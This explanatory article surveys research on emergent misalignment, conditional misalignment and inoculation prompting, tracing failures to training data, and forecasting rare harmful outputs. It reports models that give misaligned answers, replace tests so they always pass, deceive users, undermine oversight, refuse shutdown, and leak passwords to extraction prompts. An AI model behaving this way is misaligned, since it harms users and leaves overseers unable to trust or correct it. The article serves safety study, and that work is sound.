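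Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions that Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% of the time to 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. Neither figure is a base rate for ordinary use, because the questions invited misaligned answers. For example, one question that Wang and colleagues reused asks what the model would do as ruler of the world.

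Betley's team also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on the same flawed code, but with users requesting the flaws for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the flawed code could not be the whole cause, and it mattered that the first model was trained to give bad code to users who hadn't asked for it.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain this with personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can make those answers more likely by strengthening a malicious character, which also behaves badly in other ways.

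A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model writes as a malicious character with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and as a careful one otherwise. The malicious character puts flaws in half of its coding answers, and the careful one in 1%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so three answers move them from 999 to 1 against to about 125 to 1 in favour. If a teacher asks for flawed code, both characters will write it, and the odds stay the same. Real training changes weights in small steps and doesn't calculate odds between two characters, but the example shows why the same code could have different effects depending on whether the flaws were requested.

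Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to some kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Weakening it in the misaligned models reduced misalignment.

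They also found that the effect didn't depend on code. Wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance produced it too, and a model that had learned from bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the original model's misalignment to 0.1%.

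*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) investigates where such features come from in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers matched the important features to a million web pages from a pretraining dataset and found many stories about villains and domination. This supports the persona account, but showing that the stories created the features would require training a model without those stories.

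Emergent misalignment is also less general than the first experiments suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in only one run, although the two runs differed only in the random seed. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training early, when the model had already learned at least 90% of the task.

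The model's state before fine-tuning also seems to matter. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. One would expect this if fine-tuning strengthens tendencies the model already has. An investigator who examines only the 6,000 coding examples may therefore miss much of the explanation.

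### How behaviour crosses from one condition to another

In the goblin case, training rewarded the model for mentioning goblins under the Nerdy prompt, and the model also mentioned them under other prompts. This probably happened because the Nerdy reward did not discourage goblins elsewhere. The rewarded answers fit both "mention goblins when the prompt is Nerdy" and "mention goblins", so if nothing else in training separated the two rules, the model could partly learn both.

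Developers can add examples of good behaviour to the training data, but the model may still be more misaligned than standard tests show. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the other 80% were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for emergent misalignment. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

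The persona account can accommodate this result. A character who is malicious everywhere would also poison the vegetable soup, so the recipes as a whole better fit a character who is malicious only around fish. The harmless recipes therefore taught the model to misbehave only on topics related to the sea, which the standard questions did not cover.

The same thing happened with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt asked it to write its answer as Python text, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The researchers also trained newer models on the flawed code that users had requested for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the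 questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, did so only 0.3% of the time even when the questions mentioned a class.

The researchers then trained a model on the insecure code first and on good conversations afterwards, as a developer might do to repair a faulty model. After 10,000 good examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python format, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, all of them to two of the eight questions. This is probably only about ten answers out of 2,400, so the exact rate is uncertain, but GPT-4o without the insecure-code training gave none.

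Another method, inoculation prompting, deliberately ties bad behaviour to a condition. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the behaviour appropriate, and then removes the instruction when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on data that teach GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Adolf Hitler would. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the format of the training examples. The researchers also trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was removed, but the models did so almost every time when it was present.

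Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", made the models call themselves Hitler at substantial rates. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never did so and others did in up to 90% of answers, although they differed only in their random seeds. The training data had fixed the behaviour under the exact instruction, but which other instructions triggered it was largely left to chance.

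All these experiments used data that someone had made harmful on purpose. A more realistic route to misbehaviour is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task. In an experiment from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a small model earned the maximum reward both for code that solved a problem and for code that replaced the test with one that always passes. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly misaligned, but did make it more likely to deceive users and undermine oversight.

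*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a test in which background documents, like those that reduced blackmail, did not stop misalignment from spreading once a model learned to cheat on coding problems. The model had first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had not claimed that their own methods would prevent reward hacking.

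The repaired model with a rate of 0.41% is probably the most troubling case for a deployed system. Suppose that one message in 1,000 to a service combines a risky question with a request for Python, and that the same rate applies. About four responses in a million would then be misaligned, and a test with ordinary questions would almost certainly find none. If a user reported one, engineers could compare it with normal conversations and discover that the Python format made the difference. They might reasonably blame the format, because nothing in the conversation would lead them to the insecure code the model was trained on before its 10,000 good examples.

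## Can a failure be traced to particular training data?

The engineers who blamed the Python format might have found the insecure code if they could have searched the training data for examples that made the bad answers more likely. Data attribution methods are designed for this kind of search. They score each training example by its contribution to an output, and most are based on an estimate of how the output would have changed if the developer had left that example out.

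The obvious way to test whether a training example caused a failure is to retrain the model without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes far too much computation. Scoring each of a million training examples this way would require a million extra training runs.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique from statistics. They calculated how the finished weights would shift if one example counted very slightly more in training, and used the answer to estimate the effect of removing it. For a training example z and an output y, the estimate is

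change in L(y) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

- L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text, so a higher L(y) means a less likely output.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It lists, for each weight, how fast that loss would rise if the weight increased.
- ∇L(y) is the same list for the output under investigation. The ᵀ turns this list on its side, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
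- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the estimate where the other examples hold the weights firmly in place and enlarges it where they don't.
- n is the number of training examples.

A positive result means that removing z would make the output less likely, so z supported it.

Suppose a model has one weight and 1,000 training examples, and gives a wrong dose a probability of 2%. If the two gradients are 2 and 3 and the curvature is 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 3 ÷ 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.012. Removing the example would lower the probability of the wrong dose to about 1.976%. If the other examples made the curvature ten times as large, the probability would fall only to about 1.998%.

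Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple model that recognises handwritten digits. They took a digit the model had misread, picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that mistake, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

### Why the estimate is rough for large models

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both were true of the digit model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and in some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, so that H has no useful inverse. Researchers can adjust H to give it one, but the formula then estimates a slightly different counterfactual.

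The Hessian is also enormous. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers use simpler approximations instead, and their methods differ mainly in which approximation they use. Even if the calculation were perfect, the effect of removing one example would still depend heavily on the randomness of the retraining.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled influence functions up to models with 52 billion weights, using a simplified Hessian called EK-FAC. They warned that the scores match the original counterfactual poorly in neural networks. The scores are closer to how the finished model would respond to a small local adjustment, and would probably miss any large reorganisation that an example caused during training.

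One output the researchers studied came from a chatbot that refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, including Israeli coalition politics. In the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. This fits the idea that models draw on stories about AI when they misbehave. But the chatbot had been fine-tuned, and the researchers calculated influence only for the pretrained model, so the scores do not measure what fine-tuning contributed.

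### Do the scores find the right examples?

A plausible list of training texts is weak evidence of what caused a failure, since a reader can find a theme in almost any list. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained small models in pairs, one on a full body of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that could teach a particular fact or point of grammar. When only the first model answered a question correctly, the removed sentences were probably the reason, so a good tracing method should rank them near the top.

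The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the relevant construction. For sentences such as "The boy hurt himself", the best method reached only 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts such as the capital of France, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the country and the city. For the models trained on Wikipedia, most of the rest mentioned only one of the two and may have contributed to the answer indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame" for whoever supplied the data. They used models far smaller than commercial ones and trained them with only one random seed.

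In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that attribution can fail when many documents teach the same fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When a single document taught each fact, a method called TRAK identified it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK found less than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

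The researchers traced much of the trouble to two features of the standard calculation. The usual score averages over every word in a document, although only a few of those words state the fact. The usual loss also gives almost no gradient to words that the model already predicts confidently, including those of a fact it has learned well. When the researchers changed the loss and counted only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They still advise caution outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

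### Tracing through internal representations

Several newer methods compare what happens inside the model when it processes a failed answer and a training example. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for every token. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use these representations in a method they call representation gradient tracing:

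1. Choose a layer by comparing each layer's representations with those of the layer before, on a small sample of text. The method uses the layer where the two differ most, or the last layer if none stands out.
2. For the failed answer and for every training example, record the representation of the last token of the prompt. It serves as a summary of what the model has been asked.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the answer. This gives the direction in which the representation would have to change to make that answer more likely.
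4. Join the two lists into one "signature", and rank the training examples by how closely their signatures point in the same direction as that of the failed answer. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.
5. In the top-ranked examples, compare the gradients token by token to find the words that matter most.

In one test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 250 harmful examples mixed with 4,750 ordinary ones. When the model then gave harmful answers, 99.6% of the 100 training examples their method ranked highest were from the harmful set. The figure was 42.5% for the best rival method and 5.6% for influence functions. In another test, they taught models that the symbol for silver was "Na", which is sodium's symbol. The token scores picked out "Na" in the planted examples.

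These results are impressive, but they come from favourable conditions. The planted examples closely resembled the test questions, and the failures were common, with the trained models misbehaving in 78% to 100% of the tests. Li and colleagues also didn't retrain the models without the top-ranked examples.

Similarity may work less well when the training data that caused a failure looks nothing like the failure. The clinics' leaflets are scanned documents with missing decimal points, while the mother's message was a chat question that included the decimal point. The signature also uses only the first token of the answer. If the assistant starts with "The dose is" whether it then writes "5" or "50", the first token will contain little information about the error.

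### An unplanned fault in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a fault in OLMo 2 that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 is an open model from Ai2, which also publishes its training data and intermediate versions. The last training stage they examined used 378,341 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same prompt, with one answer marked as accepted and the other as rejected. The model learned to favour the accepted kind. The answers came from 20 other language models, and GPT-4o graded them.

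The researchers found the fault without looking for it. They measured how the model's answers to real users' prompts had changed during this stage, compared the changes with what each pair would teach the model, and grouped those that matched. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as bolding headings or answering "Hello" at greater length. Another contained harmful requests that the model had refused before this stage and answered after it.

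The model usually refused harmful requests on their own but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers sent it 120 requests with such instructions, 100 times each, and 7.63% of the answers were harmful. The version from before this training stage gave almost no harmful answers. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss the fault because they usually send harmful requests without formatting instructions.

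To trace the failure to training data, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that produced it. They fed a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt through the earlier version of the model, averaged the model's internal activity over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The mean of the 150 differences, which they call a probing vector, represents the direction of the change in behaviour. Adding this vector to the earlier model's activity made the model give harmful answers to up to 29% of requests that included an extra instruction, but had little effect on requests without one.

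They then did the same subtraction (accepted answer minus rejected answer) for every training pair and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the probing vector. The top pairs were mostly harmful requests where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. In one closely matching pair, a user asked for an insult in medieval English, and the accepted answer supplied one ("dumber than a turnip") while the rejected answer refused. Many people would have made the same choice, so a reviewer checking the pairs one at a time could easily have let it through.

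### Testing the suspects by retraining

So far this is a list of suspects. A high score, like statistical relevance, can belong to something that merely accompanies the cause. Xiao and Aranguri therefore changed the data and repeated the last stage of training, starting each time from the earlier version. In some runs they removed the top-ranked pairs, and in others they switched the labels so that the refusal became the accepted answer. They did the same with pairs chosen at random, by a gradient method called LESS, and by an AI judge that scored how toxic the answers were. The percentages are the shares of harmful answers after retraining, against 7.6% with the original data:

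| Change to the data | Random | LESS | AI judge | Probing vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 3,000 pairs | 6.8% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Remove 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Remove 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Switch 3,000 | 7.7% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Switch 12,000 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Switch 30,000 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Cost of ranking all pairs | – | $320 | $500 | $30 |

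Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest on the probing vector cut the harmful answers by 63%, and switching their labels cut them by 78%. Ranking by the probing vector was the cheapest method, and it gave the lowest rates of harmful answers in the table for both removing and switching. But a developer removing only 3,000 pairs would have done better with either of the other two methods.

Switching the labels on 30,000 random pairs cut harmful answers by 35%, so some of the 78% reduction probably didn't depend on finding the right pairs. Random switching may simply have weakened the stage of training that introduced the fault. Removing random pairs had much less effect, so the 63% reduction from removal is better evidence about the cause. Removal also did little harm elsewhere, whereas switching 30,000 pairs lowered the model's score on a maths test from 72.5% to about 68%.

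Retraining is the strongest test of an attribution because it measures the effect that the scores only estimate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Yu and colleagues used retraining to check that their corrections worked on facts they had not invented. When they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 8% with the standard loss and by 40% with the new one.

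Results from a single retrained model can still be misleading, since two training runs on the same data may differ. In the OLMo 2 experiments, the three random removals gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so a difference of one percentage point between methods may be due to chance. The study's margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The fall from 7.6% to 2.9% is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

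The amount of data removed also matters. Xiao and Aranguri got their largest reduction, 85%, by removing every pair that involved any of four source models. Those models wrote about 92,600 of the accepted answers, a quarter of the total, and the researchers did not report removing a similar amount of data at random for comparison.

The main experiment shows that the 30,000 pairs, as a group, caused much of the fault in models trained this way. It doesn't show that each pair contributed, and many may have been harmless. It also doesn't explain the remaining harmful answers, which could come from lower-ranked pairs or from something else in training.

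The computing required limits how often anyone can run such tests. Xiao and Aranguri studied only one behaviour in depth because every row and column of the table required another training run. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of graphics-processor time to check its attributions by retraining. Both studies needed far less computing than repeating the pretraining of a large commercial model, which the clinics would have to do to test the leaflets directly. They could instead train a smaller model with and without the leaflets, but they would have to assume that the larger model had learned from the leaflets in the same way.

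### When attribution methods disagree

An investigator who doesn't retrain the model has to trust a ranking of training examples, and the choice of method can decide which examples rank highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others measured similarity with a separate language model or counted shared words.

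The researchers measured how closely two methods' full rankings matched and how well one method's scores predicted which of two examples the other would rank higher. On the second test, where guessing would be right half the time, only pairs of methods of the same kind were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Among pairs of different kinds, the only ones above 65% had one method based on shared words and another based on similarity scores from a separate model. The full rankings from gradients and from those similarity scores were almost uncorrelated.

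Even related methods could produce very different rankings. Influence functions and plain gradient comparisons correlated little over the full data, although each could predict well which of two examples the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that this limited agreement explains why different methods often do equally well on practical tasks. But the agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the test fits a new equation for each output and would also count as successful if one method consistently reversed the other's order.

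The methods disagree partly because they measure different kinds of similarity. Methods based on shared words often matched two examples because both contained the same standard instructions. Methods based on gradients or internal states tended to group examples by the kind of response they called for, and sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date.

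Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could use their findings to pick a method that supports a claim about the data when other methods don't. If the company that scanned the clinics' leaflets faced a lawsuit, its experts could run all 12 methods and present the one that ranked the leaflets lowest. The patients' experts could do the opposite. A court could reduce the problem by asking both sides to name their methods before seeing any results. Retraining would help more, because it could show which rankings were right. Schoenegger and Roth didn't retrain any models to check this. They studied models with at most 8 billion weights and used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights.

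### What is different about rare failures

In the OLMo 2 case, the behaviour was common enough to study, the data were public, and the aim was to explain a rate. An investigator trying to explain one rare failure of a commercial system may have none of these advantages.

Influence is often spread very thinly across the training data. Grosse and colleagues found that a few texts had much more influence than the rest, but that the total was still spread over many texts. Several texts can also teach a model the same thing. If any 100 of the clinics' 10,000 leaflets were enough to teach the model to drop decimal points, removing one leaflet would change nothing. A perfect leave-one-out score would then be zero for every leaflet, even though the leaflets together were entirely responsible for the failure.

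Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts they tested. When they retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and without many that mentioned only one, it still got about 400 of them right, so no sentence stating those 400 facts was necessary for the right answers.

Attribution also requires examples of the failure. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled about 3.2 million answers from two versions of the model. If a failure occurred once in a million answers, regardless of the input, a developer would need about 150 million answers to collect 150 examples. Testing a repair would be just as hard. The OLMo 2 researchers could measure each retrained model with 12,000 answers, but if the failure rate were one in a million, they would probably have seen no failures before or after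 the repair.

The clinics are in a better position because they know which messages are risky. They should expect about 240 errors among 12,000 answers to messages with a needless zero. If retraining without the suspected leaflets cut the error rate by 63%, they should expect about 89 errors, a difference that is easy to detect. An investigator should therefore try to find the risky kind of input before searching the training data.

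Most outsiders can't search the data. Xiao and Aranguri chose the OLMo family because they knew of no other recent, competitive open models with published post-training data and intermediate versions. Companies can investigate their own models, as OpenAI did with the goblins, but the public has to rely on what they choose to report. The warning about choosing a convenient method is more serious in these cases, because nobody outside the company could try another one.

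Even with open data and unlimited computing, investigators could explain the error rate without explaining the failure that prompted the investigation. Suppose retraining on clean leaflets would lower the assistant's error rate on messages like the mother's from 2% to 1%. The original leaflets would then be responsible for half of these errors. The assistant writes "50" when the random number is above 0.98, and after retraining it would do so only above 0.99. The mother's number was 0.991, so she would still have received the wrong dose, while a parent whose number was 0.985 would have received the right one.

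A single leaflet has far less effect. If 10,000 leaflets contributed equally to the extra percentage point, each moved the boundary by one millionth and would change about one in a million answers to such messages.

Even this comparison is simplified, because a retrained model might word its reply differently. The random number 0.991 would then decide some other token, and the dose would depend on the next number. If the clinics had not saved the random numbers, they could tell the mother only that there was about a 50% chance that clean leaflets would have prevented the error.

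## How can the rate of an unseen failure be estimated?

Tracing a failure to its training data requires examples of the failure, and a developer about to release a model may not have any. Testing that finds no failures still limits how common the failure can be. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it gives a bound of about 0.1% after 3,000 tests without a failure.

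If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, any failure rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But at ten million responses a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day, so a developer can't tell from these tests whether to expect thousands of failures a day or none. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

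The bound also applies only to uses like those in the test. If the clinics' engineers wrote 3,000 test messages themselves and never typed a needless zero, as in "5.0ml", the bound would not cover messages that contain one. Sending 30 messages 100 times each would produce 3,000 answers, but 30 messages are far too few to represent what patients send. If the software that checks the answers misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

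### Extrapolating from near-failures

The rule of three counts all harmless answers equally, even though some queries were much more likely than others to produce a harmful one. A model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering one query harmfully and a 1 in a billion chance with another, but testing each once would almost certainly produce two harmless answers. Jones and colleagues distinguish such queries by measuring each one's elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the harmful behaviour. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query will be in a much larger deployment.

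Their method first turns each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score uses natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.63, 1% gives −1.53, 50% gives 0.37 and 90% gives 2.25. The score can take any value, so any extrapolated score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next, they rank the queries by score and take the ten highest. For each of these, they compare the score with the share of test queries that scored at least as high, which is 1 in 1,000 for the top query in a test of 1,000, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. They fit a straight line through the ten points:

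log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b.

In a deployment of n queries, the riskiest one should be at about the level that a share of 1/n exceeds. Putting 1/n into the equation gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie on a line with a = −3.29 and b = −13.16. The line then gives these values:

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its probability of failure |
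|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.9 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | −1.2 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 44% |

Only the top two rows fall within the range of the test. No test query had much more than a 1 in 800 chance of failing, so a developer who sampled one answer to each would probably have seen no failures. Yet the riskiest of 100,000 queries is forecast to fail about one time in five.

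A forecast like this depends heavily on ten queries. In the example, the score rises by 0.7 with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. If chance differences among those ten had made the rise 0.5 instead, with the same score at 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 19% to 9%.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. They justify this choice only by an analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's average loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Searching through more queries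 for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. This intuition is not a proof, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then checked the forecasts against the larger sets. For comparison, they used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test and extrapolates from that. The shape of this curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the straight-line fit uses only the riskiest ones.

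The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50) for the straight line and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The straight-line forecasts were usually fairly accurate, with 72% falling within a factor of ten of the true value. But the rest must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 for the average error to be as high as 1.7.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a developer who underestimates a risk may release a model that should have been held back. The straight line gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that lets developers penalise underestimates more than overestimates. It also gives a finite penalty to an estimate of zero, which would receive an infinite penalty under an ordinary logarithmic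 score.

Larger tests improved the straight line's forecasts much more than the baseline's. When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 queries from a test of 100, the baseline's error was slightly lower, at 2.10 against 2.15 for the straight line. With 1,000 test queries, the straight line's error fell to 1.29, while the baseline's fell only to 2.03. A test of 100 queries may be too small for its top ten to show how the most extreme queries behave.

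The difference between the methods was greater when the researchers forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. The straight line was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the baseline by a factor of 2,000 or more. In a less adversarial case, a model answered multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, under many system prompts. The straight line's forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and the baseline's by 12. When no system prompt in the small test made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

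Most of the chemical and biological forecasts were of the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of any harmful answer using importance sampling, a more efficient way of estimating small probabilities. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This was an easier test, since the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one. The queries were also made by rewording each of 309 originals 25 times and were divided at random, so most originals probably had versions in both sets.

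The same rewordings show that a developer who tests only one version of a message can greatly underestimate the risk of a harmful answer. For one harmful question, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 28% chance with a rewording that meant much the same. The rewording was not designed to get around the model's safety training.

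### When the test misses a kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, mathematically analyzed the sources of the straight-line method's errors. They found that the method tends to overestimate the worst risk even when its assumption about the shape of the tail is correct. This bias depends on how many scores the developer uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. It is positive for nearly every combination a developer would choose in practice, including ten scores and a deployment 100 times larger than the test.

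Part of the reason is that the ten scores never lie exactly on a line, and their random scatter makes the least-squares line flatter on average. A flatter line reaches a share of one in 100,000 at a higher score, so the developer expects a worse query than the deployment will probably contain. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low.

The real tail may also be curved. This adds to the overestimate if very high scores become rare faster than the straight line implies, and cancels some of it if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at four scores on real chatbot conversations, including reply length and toxicity, and found that the tails differed greatly. The straight line may therefore work well for one kind of failure and badly for another, even in the same conversations.

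The most dangerous mistake occurs when the deployment contains a separate group of risky messages and the test includes none of them. In the clinics' case, about 50 of every million messages contain a needless zero, and each of these has a 2% chance of causing a tenfold error. That is only one message in 20,000, so a test of 1,000 messages has about a 95% chance of including none. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary messages, which almost never cause a tenfold error. Engineers who extrapolated from these scores might conclude that even the worst of a million messages had a one in a billion chance of causing one.

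The engineers would see nothing wrong with their line, which might fit all ten points perfectly because it would correctly describe ordinary messages. Using the 20 highest scores or measuring each score more precisely wouldn't help. They would need a larger test, or some other reason to include messages with the zero.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed two small experiments to have this problem. In one, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about one in 670 had many. They chose this proportion so that a small test would usually miss the difficult grids and the deployment would usually contain about three.

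### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly divide a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and compare its forecasts with the worst results in the deployment set. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce the difference, while penalising changes to its other behaviour.

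A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In a simple version of the second experiment, the researchers told a language model to keep a password secret, then tested it with prompts meant to extract it. Before training, the line gave the most effective prompt about a 35% chance of success, but the true figure was 93%. After training, the forecast and the true figure were both about 98%, so the forecast had become accurate even though the model was slightly worse at protecting the password against the most effective prompt.

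For their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any update that would have made the model more likely to fail on a task. This version cut the squared forecast error for the worst password prompt by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen in training, while ordinary training against leaks cut it by a factor of less than 20. Both methods made the worst leak extremely unlikely, but the new one changed the model's ordinary conversation far less.

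On the grids, the new method improved the forecasts 14-fold and ordinary training improved them 15-fold. After the researchers corrected each set of forecasts for its remaining bias, the improvements rose to 52-fold with the new method and 26-fold with ordinary training. The agent's worst performance also improved more with the new method.

The language model in the main password experiment had only 0.6 billion weights, and the researchers had created the rare failures themselves. The training pools contained both the ordinary tasks and the rare, difficult ones. The results therefore show that a developer can use the method to make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but the clinics could not have used it this way until they had some messages with needless zeros to train on.

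### Replaying real conversations

Developers with an earlier model in use can avoid some of these problems by testing the new one on the messages people actually send. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and discard the rest.
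2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another model to grade the replies for each known or newly found kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies from the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

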